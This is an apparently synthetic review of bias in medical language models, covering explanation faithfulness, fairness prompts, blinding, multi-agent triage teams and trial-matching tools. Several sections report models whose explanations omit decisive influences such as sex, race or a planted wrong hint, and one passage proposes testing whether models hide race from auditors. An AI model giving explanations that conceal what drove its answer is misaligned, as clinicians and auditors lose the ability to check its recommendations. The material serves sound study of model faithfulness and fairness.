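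Comparing the 3% with the 0.03% can mislead because they measure different things. A fairer comparison uses how often gender decided the choice. In 1,000 choices, the models consider 5,000 doctors, about half of them women. If a woman's name adds 2.5 percentage points to a doctor's chance of being recommended, about 62 of the 1,000 recommended doctors (2,500 × 0.025) are women who would not have been chosen with a man's name. If the models' reasons mentioned gender whenever it was decisive, about 6% of them would mention it, roughly 200 times the actual share. The reasons may omit gender partly because they are short, since a good rating and a low fee are enough to fill two sentences.

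A doctor's position in the list had a share of 8.2% but appeared in at most 4% of reasons. So the models also almost always left out an influence that is unrelated to race or gender and that nobody would find offensive to mention.

### Are medical explanations faithful?

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what actually influenced the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues showed that an explanation can be convincing without being faithful. In one experiment, they arranged the example questions in a prompt so that the right answer was always "(A)". The models then chose "(A)" more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and their step-by-step explanations justified the wrong answers without mentioning the pattern. Arcuschin and colleagues later found such after-the-fact justifications in ordinary prompts with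 no planted bias, according to *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026).

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, give an example about hiring a nurse. GPT-3.5 preferred a 26-year-old woman to a 54-year-old man in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and kept everything else the same, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70%. Its explanations cited age and personal qualities, but never gender.

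They turned this comparison into a measure. For each detail in a question, they estimate how much changing it changes the model's answers, and how often the model's explanations present it as an influence. Then

faithfulness = correlation between the two, across all the details

A score of 1 means that explanations cite details in proportion to their effect. On medical questions, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes gave misleading explanations of which evidence had influenced their answers.

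A high score can still hide the omission that matters most for fairness, as these invented figures show.

| Detail | Effect on the answer | Explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | 0.6 | 90% |
| Vital signs | 0.5 | 80% |
| Medical history | 0.2 | 30% |
| Sex | 0.1 | 0% |

The correlation is 0.99, even though sex affects the answer and the explanations never mention it. Matton and colleagues therefore argue for reporting the kinds of detail that explanations leave out, as well as the overall score.

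#### Taking out the evidence a model cites

Another method is to remove a piece of evidence the model cited and check whether the answer changes. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) did this with ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions, and about 10% of removals changed the answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested six other models on 150 questions and found that 23.3% of the cited clinical concepts were necessary for the answer.

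These figures may make the explanations look worse than they are. A doctor might diagnose pneumonia from a fever, a cough, crackling sounds in the chest and a shadow on the X-ray. The diagnosis would be the same without the cough, but the cough was still part of the evidence. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one step at a time gives only a lower limit on how much the steps matter.

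Bolla and colleagues also found that cited concepts were necessary less often when the answer was correct (21.2%) than when it was wrong (39.8%). They interpret this to mean that models reach correct answers by shortcuts, but the difference could also be a by-product of the method. An easy question contains plenty of evidence for the right answer, so removing one concept doesn't change the answer. When a model is unsure, its answer may change after any edit, or even without one. These models gave their usual answer in only about 88% of repeated runs on average, so this method needs a retest floor as much as a paired audit does.

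#### Adding a false hint

Researchers get clearer evidence when they plant an influence themselves, because they know what it is. Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each question saying that a wrong option was correct. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude acknowledged the hint in 51% of its explanations, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did.

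This is the strongest evidence that a medical explanation can omit a decisive influence. It also shows that models differ in how much they disclose, and that disclosing an influence doesn't mean resisting it, since Claude followed 80% of the wrong hints. Afolabi and colleagues also tried a version of the 2023 experiment, always putting the correct option in the same position in the examples. This had almost no effect, so not every older weakness persists in newer models.

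### Why silence about race doesn't show an intent to conceal

A model that leaves race out of its explanation is concealing the influence of race only if it has some internal representation that race affected its answer and omits race for that reason. None of these audits tested for either condition.

There are simpler explanations, since the reason a model gives doesn't have to describe what produced its answer. Clinical writers justify decisions by citing symptoms and test results, so a model trained on their writing will tend to do the same. Later training may make the model less likely to cite race as a reason, whether or not race had an effect. The models also described their own cost weights poorly, even though these weren't a sensitive subject, which suggests a general limit on their ability to describe themselves.

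People also leave influences out of the reasons they give, without meaning to deceive anyone. In an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and favoured the pair on the far right. When asked why, they cited the quality of the stockings, and none mentioned the pair's position.

If a model would have made the same recommendation for a patient of any race, its stated reason can leave out race and still be accurate. An auditor can't tell from the reason alone whether the recommendation would have been the same.

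Researchers would have reason to suspect concealment if a model cited race in its extended reasoning but left it out of the explanation for the reader, or if it mentioned race less often when the prompt warned that an auditor would check. They could test for both.

### What a reason can still tell a clinician

A model can give an accurate reason for a decision without revealing that identity mattered, because identity may have shaped the evidence before the model read it. The table shows what an accurate reason would include for each way identity can affect a decision.

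| Route | An accurate reason would mention | Would swapping the name, race or sex detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic substitution | A diagnosis common in that group | Yes |
| Proxy | Ambulance arrival or insurance | No, if the proxy stays the same |
| Stigmatising language | Poor compliance or doubtful pain | No, if the notes stay the same |
| Direct effect of a label | The patient's race or sex | Yes |

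In the first three rows, a clinician can question the model's stated reason. An explanation that gives IIH as the diagnosis and recommends an appointment should prompt the clinician to ask what ruled out a tumour or a clot. GPT-5.4-mini's diagnoses for the 25-year-old women never mentioned a mass, and a doctor could notice that omission without knowing anything about the model. A doctor who reads that a patient has low priority because of frequent visits can decide that those visits are irrelevant to today's chest pain.

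A clinician can also check the facts in the model's stated reason. If the reason given is a normal pulse but the chart records 130 beats a minute, the recommendation rests on an error, whatever else influenced it. The reader's medical knowledge matters for this kind of check. When Afolabi and colleagues had people rate answers to patients' questions, five physicians distinguished clearly between the three models, while ten laypeople rated all three about equally well.

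Bolla and colleagues advise treating an explanation as a hypothesis about the model's reasoning. A hospital can test it by deleting the detail the explanation cites and rerunning the case several times. But the hospital needs a paired audit to find out whether race mattered, because it has to know what the model would have recommended for an otherwise identical patient of another race.

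## Do fairness instructions, blinding or team deliberation close the gap?

Telling a model to be impartial seldom makes its triage decisions more equal, and sometimes makes them less equal. Blinding (removing identity details before the model sees the case) stops those details from changing the decision, but it can reduce accuracy when it also hides the patient's age or sex. Discussion between several copies of the same model leaves the racial gap roughly unchanged.

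### Telling the model to be fair

If professing impartiality changes allocation decisions, a model should treat patients more alike when its prompt states the principle. Young and Matthews tested this in *EquiTriage* by telling five models to consider only clinical severity and to "treat identical clinical presentations identically regardless of who the patient is."

The table compares this prompt with the ordinary one and with a prompt to reason step by step. Each cell gives the flip rate when the patient's sex and name change, then the net tilt (the surplus of flips against one sex, per 100 pairs).

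| Model | Ordinary prompt | Fairness instruction | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0%; 4.4 against women | 11.3%; 4.1 against women | 57.5%; 8.6 against women |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7%; 1.7 against women | 11.7%; 0.6 against women | 11.6%; none |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9%; 0.5 against women | 38.1%; 4.2 against men | 46.9%; 3.5 against men |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7%; 0.5 against men | 34.3%; 0.8 against women | 46.9%; 0.9 against women |
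| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8%; 1.8 against men | 48.9%; 1.0 against men | 63.9%; 3.4 against men |

The fairness instruction clearly helped Gemini. Its tilt against women fell by about two-thirds, to a size that chance could explain, and it agreed with the nurses' ratings as closely as before. DeepSeek, which had the largest tilt, hardly changed.

GPT-4.1-Nano treated women and men almost alike with the ordinary prompt, but the fairness instruction nearly quadrupled its flip rate and tilted its decisions against men about as much as DeepSeek's were tilted against women. Mistral's flip rate nearly tripled, but the flips didn't clearly favor either sex.

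Young and Matthews suggest that a fairness instruction can draw a model's attention to the patient's sex. The instruction could also make the model's answers less stable for everyone, which would raise the flip rate even if sex played no part. They measured the retest floor only for Gemini with the ordinary prompt, so the higher flip rates alone can't show which explanation is right. The new tilt in GPT-4.1-Nano is better evidence of an effect of sex, because random flips should split evenly.

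A patient's background can still affect a model's triage decisions even under an explicit instruction to ignore it. In an audit of children's triage, *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) listed race, language, insurance, housing and other details in every prompt as invalid grounds for a decision. They then added one line of such context to each of 352 emergency records, which changed the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) level in 5.27% to 41.18% of cases, depending on the model. Most models gave identical answers when the researchers repeated a case without changes, so random variation explains little of this.

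Lines that describe the majority also changed the level. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model, adding "English" as the patient's language changed it in 19.0% of cases, compared with 25.9% for adding that the patient needed an interpreter. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from adding any extra line. Every prompt contained the rule, so the audit can't show whether the models would have done worse without it.

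Training made more difference. Aljohani and colleagues also trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B on more than 117,000 triage cases, most of them with levels that nurses had assigned. With the same rule in the prompt, the added lines changed the trained copy's triage level in 5.27% of cases, compared with 16.02% for the untrained copy. The trained copy still raised the urgency every time the researchers added that the child was having a seizure, so it hadn't simply learned to ignore additions. But adding that the child had arrived during a busy night or weekend changed its level in 13.4% of cases, usually to a less urgent one, although the prompt had ruled out arrival time as a reason.

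*SDoH-Aware Narrative Anchoring Bias in Medical LLMs for Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support* (Choudhury and Saha, 2026) compared prompts with and without an instruction to ignore writing style and background, using exam questions rather than allocation decisions. The study took 300 cases from an existing dataset that presents each case in three patient voices, and counted the cases a model got right in one voice and wrong in another. With the instruction, the share of such cases barely changed for the largest of three Qwen2.5 models (32.0% to 31.7%), fell slightly for the middle one, and rose from 36.7% to 43.0% for the smallest.

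### Asking for step-by-step reasoning

Step-by-step reasoning might help if it made a model attend to the pulse and blood pressure instead of the patient's sex. Young and Matthews expected it to lower flip rates. They prompted the models to assess the complaint, check the vital signs and estimate the resources needed before choosing a level.

Flip rates rose in four of the five models, and DeepSeek's tilt against women nearly doubled. All five models agreed less with the nurses. The next table reports that agreement using a form of kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. As before, 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

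| Model | Ordinary | Fairness instruction | Step by step | Blinded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.598 | 0.601 | 0.006 | 0.584 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.535 | 0.510 | 0.359 | 0.446 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 0.496 | 0.431 | 0.366 | 0.456 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 0.458 | 0.417 | 0.268 | 0.417 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 0.436 | 0.372 | −0.017 | 0.208 |

Gemini's flip rate stayed the same only because the model had almost stopped distinguishing between patients. It put 93% of them at level 1, compared with 1.6% under the ordinary prompt.

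Young and Matthews think that a model forced to list risk factors treats each one as a reason for more urgency. The way they collected the answers could also explain part of the collapse. The prompt numbered its steps from 1 to 4 and asked for the level at the end, and each reply was limited to 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. If long replies broke off before giving a level and the extraction program picked up a step number instead, it would have recorded many false level 1s. Rereading a sample of Gemini's replies would show whether this happened.

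In *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, by contrast, Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 286 published diagnostic quiz cases, varying the patient's race and sex. They found 14 significant differences in accuracy under two other prompts and none when they asked the models to think step by step. The step-by-step prompt didn't reduce overall accuracy.

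The study by Horiuchi and colleagues is weak evidence that reasoning removes bias, because there may have been little bias to remove. It made 288 comparisons without correcting for multiple comparisons, and about 14 would look significant by chance. Finding none among the 96 step-by-step comparisons is a little surprising, but those comparisons overlap heavily. The study suggests that the damage in *EquiTriage* came from that prompt, those models or the triage scale, rather than from step-by-step reasoning in general.

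### Removing identity before the model sees it

Blinding hides the patient's personal details, so it doesn't depend on the model following a principle. Young and Matthews deleted the line with the patient's name, age and sex and replaced "he" and "she" with "they". Gemini's flip rate fell from 11.7% to 0.5%, about the same as its retest floor, and GPT-4.1-Nano's fell from 9.9% to 4.8%.

Blinding didn't lower the flip rates of the other three models, but their remaining flips are random, because blinding makes the two versions of a case identical. In DeepSeek, blinding removed the bias against women (the directional ratio fell from 2.15 to 1.00), but the model's ordinary inconsistency remained.

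#### The role of age in DeepSeek-V3.1

Young and Matthews also tried partial blinding, which removed the name and sex but kept the age. DeepSeek's directional ratio was then 1.25, compared with 2.15 under the ordinary prompt and 1.00 under full blinding. They conclude that age, alone or in combination with clinical details, accounts for the remaining bias.

The two blinded results aren't comparable, however. For full blinding, the researchers compared two blinded versions of each case. For the gentler form, they compared one blinded version with the original, which still showed the name and sex. Suppose DeepSeek put a woman at level 3 when it could see her sex and at level 2 when it couldn't. That would count as a flip, but the bias would be in the original answer. The ratio of 1.25 may therefore reflect bias in the unblinded answers. If the gentler test also compared two blinded versions,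 both would contain the same age and neither would mention sex, so they would again be identical and the ratio should be close to 1.

Age seems to affect how strongly DeepSeek responds to a patient's sex when it is given both. With the ordinary prompt, the directional ratio was 1.87 for patients aged 18 to 44, 2.90 for those aged 45 to 64, and 1.97 for older patients. This is a reason to audit each age group separately, but it doesn't show that a hospital must hide a patient's age to remove the bias.

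#### What the model loses

Keeping age visible matters because age is often clinically relevant. Young and Matthews had decided that a remedy should lower agreement with the nurses by no more than 0.05. Full blinding stayed within this limit for Gemini, Mistral and GPT-4.1-Nano, but it lowered agreement by 0.089 for DeepSeek and 0.228 for Nemotron. Hiding age probably explains some of these losses.

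Blinding could do more harm in a real department than the audit measured, because the audit covered only adults and excluded 4,577 obstetric visits, leaving out the patients for whom age or sex matters most. A blinded model couldn't apply the rule that puts a feverish newborn at level 2 or higher, and it might miss an ectopic pregnancy if the notes contained no other sign that the patient could be pregnant.

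A hospital could instead remove only the details it considers irrelevant to the question. Names are easy to remove from nearly every triage case. The hospital could keep the patient's sex for abdominal pain, where it changes which diagnoses are possible, and remove it for a sprained wrist. The choice is harder for chest pain. Knowing the patient's sex should make a model more careful with women, but DeepSeek and Gemini became less careful, so hiding it from these models would probably protect women.

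#### Running the case both ways

Young and Matthews describe another option: running every case twice, once with the patient described as a man and once as a woman, and using the more common answer. If the two answers differ, neither is more common, so the hospital needs a rule for breaking ties.

Taking the more urgent level would be cautious. With DeepSeek, it would move women up in about 8.2 of every 100 cases and men up in 3.8, although random variation would cause many of those moves. The rule would treat both sexes alike, but it would give staff more patients to see urgently. It would also erase the difference if a man and a woman with the same abdominal pain should get different levels, so the method suits race and names better than sex.

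### What happens when five copies discuss the patient

Some medical AI systems use several language models, or several copies of one, that compare answers before reaching a decision. Developers hope that this will correct individual errors. It can do so only if the errors differ. Suppose each of five copies has the same bias b and its own random error e. The average of their answers is then off by

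b + (e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄ + e₅) / 5

The random errors partly cancel, but the bias stays the same.

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested such teams on 120 cases from the Boston emergency database. They inserted one word for race, as in "a 47-year-old Black male", and changed nothing else. Each team consisted of five copies, or agents, of one model: Qwen3, Mistral Small 3.1, MedGemma, Phi-4 or Llama 3.3.

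Each agent first answered alone, giving an ESI level and decisions on tests, imaging, admission, pain relief and mental health referral. Over two rounds of discussion, the agents then read some of their colleagues' decisions and updated their own. In a final call, the model took the role of the senior physician, read the case and all five decisions, and chose the team's answer.

The researchers tested four arrangements of five agents, which differed in who could read whose answers. In the first, every agent read the other four. In the second, the agents formed a ring and each read its two neighbours. In the third, they formed a chain and each read only the one before it. In the fourth, a central agent read the other four, and they read only the central agent. Five models and four arrangements made 20 combinations, and the researchers ran every case three times in each.

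All 20 combinations rated the Black versions as more urgent than the white ones on average, both before and after the discussion. The final gap favoured Black patients in 57 of the 60 runs and was exactly zero in the other three. Hispanic patients also got more urgent ratings than white patients in 19 combinations, and Asian patients did in 18.

The gaps were small, ranging from 0.014 to 0.086 of an ESI level before the discussion and from 0.019 to 0.069 afterwards. The average over all 20 combinations was 0.044 both times.

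Wang and colleagues emphasise that every model has at least one arrangement in which discussion fails to shrink the gap, which they call amplification. The gap grew in 12 combinations, shrank in seven and stayed the same in one, but the changes may be mostly noise. The four arrangements are identical before the agents exchange anything, so a model's starting gap should be the same in all of them, yet Mistral's ranged from 0.022 to 0.086. A difference between arrangements would have to be larger than that spread to mean much. The evidence that discussion doesn't remove the gap is much stronger than the evidence for any ranking of the arrangements.

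Wang and colleagues compare their results with *EquiTriage* and with *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (2026), a general benchmark in which teams of agents amplified bias. That benchmark tests how teams behave when their prompts tell them to consider race, age and gender, an instruction Wang and colleagues did not give their agents.

#### Agreement without equality

In one case, a 47-year-old man with a history of cardiac arrest had a fever two days after a procedure. All five Qwen3 agents put the white version at level 3. Three put the Black version at level 2 and two put it at level 3. After one round of discussion, those two moved to level 2, so the team's answers were unanimous for both versions but one level apart.

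Wang and colleagues call this disparity laundering, because either answer looks like a sound consensus to someone who sees only one version. The agents agreed more after discussion in 16 of the 20 combinations, yet in 15 the gap was still at least 80% of its original size. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026) reports that models answering medical questions also agree more after consulting each other, but their agreement becomes a worse guide to when they should defer.

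Checking accuracy by race would also have missed the gap. In the 60 cases where the researchers compared the teams' answers with the level recorded in the database, the average error differed by at most 0.044 of a level between the Black and white versions.

A team with one agent from each of the five models did somewhat better. Its gap fell from 0.044 to 0.017 during the discussion, ending lower than in any of the 20 single-model combinations, and its average error matched the lowest of theirs. It still favoured the Black version in all three runs. Different models might cancel some of each other's bias, but three runs of one arrangement are too few to show this.

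In *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, Xing and Gouliev (2026) got a more encouraging result with a different kind of system. They gave DeepSeek V3 one agent that searched the web and another that consulted a store of past cases with experts' lists of likely diagnoses. The average difference between racial groups in how the system ranked the key diagnoses fell from 0.26 to 0.16, though not every measure improved. The test used only ten cases, and DeepSeek alone had shown no significant racial difference in any of them. Access to an expert's list also leaves an agent less room to vary its answer with race, so the benefit may come from the information rather than the teamwork.

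### Instructions at the end, and self-correction

Wang and colleagues tried three remedies that kept the same team. The first added a fairness instruction to the final call. The second removed the word for race from the text given to that call. The third warned every agent that language models can rely on stereotypes, and asked it to decide exactly as it would for an identical patient from any group. The table gives the average, smallest and largest gaps across the 20 combinations. All the gaps favour Black patients.

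| Stage or remedy | Average gap | Smallest to largest |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 0.044 | 0.014–0.086 |
| After discussion | 0.044 | 0.019–0.069 |
| Fairness instruction at the end | 0.045 | 0.014–0.072 |
| Race removed at the end | 0.044 | 0.014–0.072 |
| Self-correction by every agent | 0.071 | 0.044–0.092 |

Neither change to the final call had a consistent effect. The agents had already chosen their levels, and the final call's input still included them. If all five agents put the Black version at level 2, removing the word "Black" from that input adds no grounds for choosing level 3. Because all five agents had seen the patient's race, this is a failure of late masking rather than of blinding.

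Self-correction made the gap larger in 17 of the 20 combinations and on average in every model. Phi-4's gap more than doubled, from 0.033 to 0.078. Wang and colleagues didn't test why, but a warning about discrimination may lead a model to take extra care with patients from groups that usually suffer it, which would widen a gap that already favours them.

Some of the *EquiTriage* results fit that explanation. The fairness instruction shifted GPT-4.1-Nano and Gemini in women's favour, which reduced Gemini's bias but created a bias in GPT-4.1-Nano. DeepSeek hardly changed, and Mistral shifted slightly the other way. Researchers could test the explanation by warning the models about bias against white patients or men and checking whether the shift reverses.

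A hospital would not have detected the problem by reading the agents' rationales. In an additional run with Qwen3 and Mistral, the agents wrote a rationale for each decision. The teams gave the Black and white versions different levels in 62 of 720 pairs, and none of the 1,983 rationales behind those decisions mentioned race. The full set of 23,021 rationales contained 12 mentions of demographics.

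### Giving each agent a different version

Wang and colleagues' own remedy has the team compare versions of the patient's description that differ in race. Four agents read versions in which the patient is white, Black, Hispanic and Asian, respectively, and the fifth reads a version that doesn't mention race. After the usual discussion, the final decision draws on the five agents' decisions and the version without race.

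For example, the ordinary Qwen3 team put one patient at level 4 when white and level 3 when Black in two of its three runs. In the mixed team, the agent with the white version started at level 4 and the agent with the Black version at level 3. After two rounds, all five agents were at level 3.

The mixed team sees every patient in the same five versions, so its final decision can't depend on the patient's race. The design therefore guarantees a gap of zero, regardless of the discussion. The researchers instead compared the team's agent that had the Black version with the one that had the white version after the last round.

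When every agent could read all the others, this internal gap was 67% to 94% smaller than the ordinary team's final gap, and in the ring it was 33% to 100% smaller. In the chain, the gap remained in Qwen3 and Llama and grew in the other three models, reaching 0.138 in Mistral, probably because each agent could read only one colleague's answer. Results with a central agent were mixed, and in Mistral the gap reversed. The versions always went to the agents in the same order, so an agent's position may have affected the results as well as the version it read.

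An internal gap matters less for patients than it appears to, because it shows that the agents failed to reconcile their views, not that the team treats patients differently by race. Even in the Mistral chain, a Black patient and a white patient with the same notes would go through the same process.

#### Simpler ways to get the same result

Wang and colleagues also tested removing race from the text that every agent reads, and averaging the final decisions across versions. Like the mixed team, both methods guarantee a gap of zero. The table gives the average error in ESI levels, compared with the recorded levels for 60 cases, when every agent could read the others.

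| Model | Ordinary team | Race removed for every agent | Average across versions | Mixed versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.806 | 0.800 | 0.806 | 0.794 |
| Mistral | 0.931 | 0.933 | 0.931 | 0.911 |
| MedGemma | 0.806 | 0.828 | 0.806 | 0.828 |
| Phi-4 | 0.739 | 0.739 | 0.739 | 0.728 |
| Llama | 1.003 | 1.011 | 1.003 | 1.011 |

No method is clearly more accurate than the others, so removing race from the start is the easiest to justify. Averaging requires a full team run for every version. The mixed team makes no more calls than an ordinary team, but a team makes 16 calls per patient (five agents answering three times each, plus the final call), while a single model makes one. For every model except Mistral, the single model was about as accurate as the team. These results suggest that hiding race reduces accuracy much less than hiding age and sex together.

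Hiding race could still do harm where race helps to interpret a measurement. For example, pulse oximeters miss low oxygen more often in Black patients, and a model can't correct for this if the patient's race is hidden. The triage audits provide little evidence that models make this correction when race is included.

Wang and colleagues argue that the mixed team would still be useful when a record doesn't state the patient's race but contains proxies for it, such as how the patient arrived. They didn't test this, and the design gives some reason to doubt it. All five versions would contain the same proxies, so if ambulance arrival makes a model rate a patient as more urgent, it will influence all five agents. Wang and colleagues also cite Zhang as evidence that bias survives the removal of identity, but Zhang's cases still stated the patient's race, sex and age. How much bias remains through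 proxies after blinding is still unknown.

### How much does a small average gap matter?

The average gap of 0.044 levels is small, but it comes from whole-level differences in a minority of pairs. The final levels differed in 559 of about 7,200 pairs (7.8%), with between 14 and 45 differing out of about 360 in each of the 20 combinations. The Black version was more urgent in 438 of the 559 pairs and the white version in 121.

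The average follows from the difference between those two numbers:

(438 − 121) / 7,200 ≈ 0.044

Some of the 559 differences would have occurred without any change of race, because Wang and colleagues ran the models with some randomness. They didn't report how often the level changed when the same case was rerun. Random differences should favour each group equally, so they can't explain the surplus of 317 in one group's favour. On that basis, race changed the level in at least 4 of every 100 pairs, and possibly in about 8.

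If patients at the less urgent level wait an hour longer, a gap of 0.044 adds less than three minutes to the average white patient's wait, which a hospital could easily overlook in its monthly figures. But a patient who moves between levels waits a full hour more or less, and more than three-quarters of the moves are in the same direction.

The gap is still much smaller than the models' ordinary errors, which averaged 0.7 to 1.0 levels. It is also far smaller than the gap Lee and colleagues found between Black and white men in GPT-4o-mini, which was almost half a level. A hospital choosing between models would usually prevent more harm by picking the more accurate one than by removing a gap of this size. But it can do both, because hiding race from every agent removed the gap and barely changed the error.

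The danger also depends on which levels the patients move between. The man with the fever moved from level 3 to level 2, the level for patients who may deteriorate while they wait. A move from level 4 to level 3 mostly reflects how many tests the model predicts. A hospital would learn more about the risk to patients from an audit that counts the moves across each boundary than from the average gap.

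## What stands between a skewed recommendation and the patient today?

In most hospitals, the main safeguard is a clinician who reviews the recommendation before acting on it. But in experiments, clinicians often adopt a model's errors, and a clinician who sees one patient at a time has almost no way to notice that the model would have treated another patient differently. American and European law adds duties for hospitals and vendors, but none of the main rules limits how far recommendations may differ between groups of patients.

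Most of the published evidence on tools in live use concerns trial matching. This evidence is more encouraging than the audits that used written cases, though much of it comes from organisations with a financial interest in the tools.

### Trial matching at Cleveland Clinic

Cleveland Clinic tested Synapsis AI, a language-model system made by Dyania Health, on a real drug trial for a form of heart failure in which misfolded protein stiffens the heart. The system checked the records of 1,476 patients whose diagnosis codes suggested the disease against 32 criteria, using laboratory values and doctors' notes. Investigators then reviewed every patient it proposed. The *Journal of Cardiac Failure* published the study in 2026, and Cleveland Clinic's *AI Can Reliably Unlock EHR Data to Determine Clinical Trial Eligibility* describes the design.

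In a random sample of 100 patients, the system answered 96.2% of 7,700 questions correctly, judged against physicians' answers. It proposed 46 patients, and the investigators considered 30 of them ready to recruit. Routine screening over the previous 90 days had missed 29 of those 30.

Cleveland Clinic's *AI-Driven Chart Review Accurately Identifies Potential Rare Disease Trial Participants* (2026) reports that 36.6% of the 30 patients the system found were Black, compared with 7.1% of the 14 found by routine screening. Those percentages represent 11 patients and one patient, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time. If the difference is real, it probably comes from where the system looked. Only 60% of its matches already had a connection to a heart failure specialist, compared with 92.8% of the patients found routinely. Investigators tend to recruit patients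 they see, so a search of the whole record system reaches people they would never meet. That would be a gain in access, and no paired audit could have detected it. But it doesn't show that the model would judge a Black patient and a white patient alike if their records were the same.

The investigators' review also catches only wrong proposals, because they don't normally review the patients the system rejects. For the study, physicians checked 200 of the 1,446 rejected patients and disagreed with two of the rejections. Cleveland Clinic reports this as a negative predictive value of 99%, but at the same rate the system would have wrongly rejected about 14 patients, roughly half as many as the 30 it found. Two errors are too few for a reliable estimate, and far too few to compare error rates by race.

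*AI Tool Adding Speed and Diversity to Cleveland Clinic Trials* (Borfitz, 2026) reports that Dyania Health's system needed no regulatory approval because a clinician always reviews the final decision on eligibility. In the study, clinicians reviewed the patients the system proposed but not most of those it rejected. Cleveland Clinic, which now offers the system to all its investigators, has invested in Dyania Health and may profit from sales of the system.

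### Cancer trials at Mount Sinai and elsewhere

Mount Sinai introduced a matching tool called PRISM across its New York hospitals in January 2026. The company Triomics built it on OncoLLM, a language-model system for cancer care. In its announcement, Mount Sinai (2026) gave no accuracy figures and no results by race or sex, but promised to publish an evaluation. In an earlier test on past records, PRISM and OncoLLM judged 63% of individual criteria correctly, according to the review *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, but the version now in use may be better.

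A larger study does report results by group. Massive Bio, which matches cancer patients with trials, evaluated its own system on 3,804 patients with advanced cancer over 12 months. Language models extract facts from each patient's record, and separate coded rules determine which trials the patient could enter. Two oncologists provided the reference answers.

The researchers scored the system with F1, which combines precision (the share of suggested matches that are right) and recall (the share of right matches that the system finds):

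F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The system scored 0.82, compared with 0.47 for GPT-4 with a plain prompt. The researchers had decided in advance that scores should differ by no more than 0.10 between demographic groups. The largest gap, between white and Black patients, was about 0.07, according to CancerNetwork's *Closing the Trial Access Gap* (2026).

A system can pass this test and still give patients unequal access. Suppose its precision is 80% for both groups, but its recall is 86% for white patients and 72% for Black patients. The F1 scores are then 0.83 and 0.76, a gap of 7 points. The system passes, although it misses 28 of every 100 suitable matches for Black patients and 14 for white patients. Lower precision for Black patients could produce the same gap. They would then get more unsuitable suggestions, which an oncologist could discard. A hospital needs separate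 figures for precision and recall to tell which problem it has.

CancerNetwork attributes the gap mainly to fragmented care histories and missing data rather than to a biased model. It also warns that the system could widen such gaps because it flags incomplete records instead of inferring what they leave out. The remedy depends on the cause, but the patient may miss a trial either way. Swapping the race in each record would reveal nothing if missing data caused the gap.

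Massive Bio (2026) owns the system, and at least two of the company's co-founders helped write the study. The study measured how well the system matched patients, so it can't show whether more of them enrolled or benefited.

### Triage tools in live use

Some American emergency departments use software to suggest a triage level. TriageGO, developed at Johns Hopkins, estimates a patient's risk of outcomes such as admission and critical illness, and proposes a level to the nurse. It uses an older kind of machine learning rather than a language model, so audits of DeepSeek or GPT-4o provide little evidence about it.

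With consumer products such as ChatGPT Health, the patient is the only safeguard. The audits of language models for hospital triage used written cases and past records, which can't show how often a nurse would have overruled the model.

### Do clinicians correct biased advice?

Clinicians could be a good safeguard if they judged each case independently. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) found that changing the patient's gender or the style of the text shifted language models' treatment advice but left clinicians' advice mostly the same. But clinicians recommended more self-care and fewer referrals when they read AI-generated versions of a case.

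The most direct evidence on biased advice predates today's models. In 2022, Adam and colleagues asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people whether to send medical help or the police in response to calls to an invented mental health crisis line. Without advice, their decisions didn't depend on the caller's race or religion. When a biased model recommended calling the police for Black and Muslim men, both groups called the police for these men more often. When the model only flagged a risk of violence, without recommending a response, its bias did not affect their decisions.

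A year later, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose the cause of sudden breathing failure. Advice from a deliberately biased model, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in every patient aged 80 or over, lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model didn't significantly help.

Recent experiments with language models have mostly tested whether clinicians catch ordinary errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on using and criticising AI. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. For half of them, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases.

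The physicians who could see the flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7) on diagnostic reasoning. If scores on the three cases with sound advice were unaffected, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. About 70% of participants consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the loss among those who read it may have been larger. These physicians were evidently vulnerable despite their training, but the trial had no untrained group to show whether the training helped.

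Good advice can help patients of both groups about equally. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 American physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain, played by either a white man or a Black woman with the same script. After the physicians consulted GPT-4, accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among those who saw the man and from 63% to 80% among those who saw the woman.

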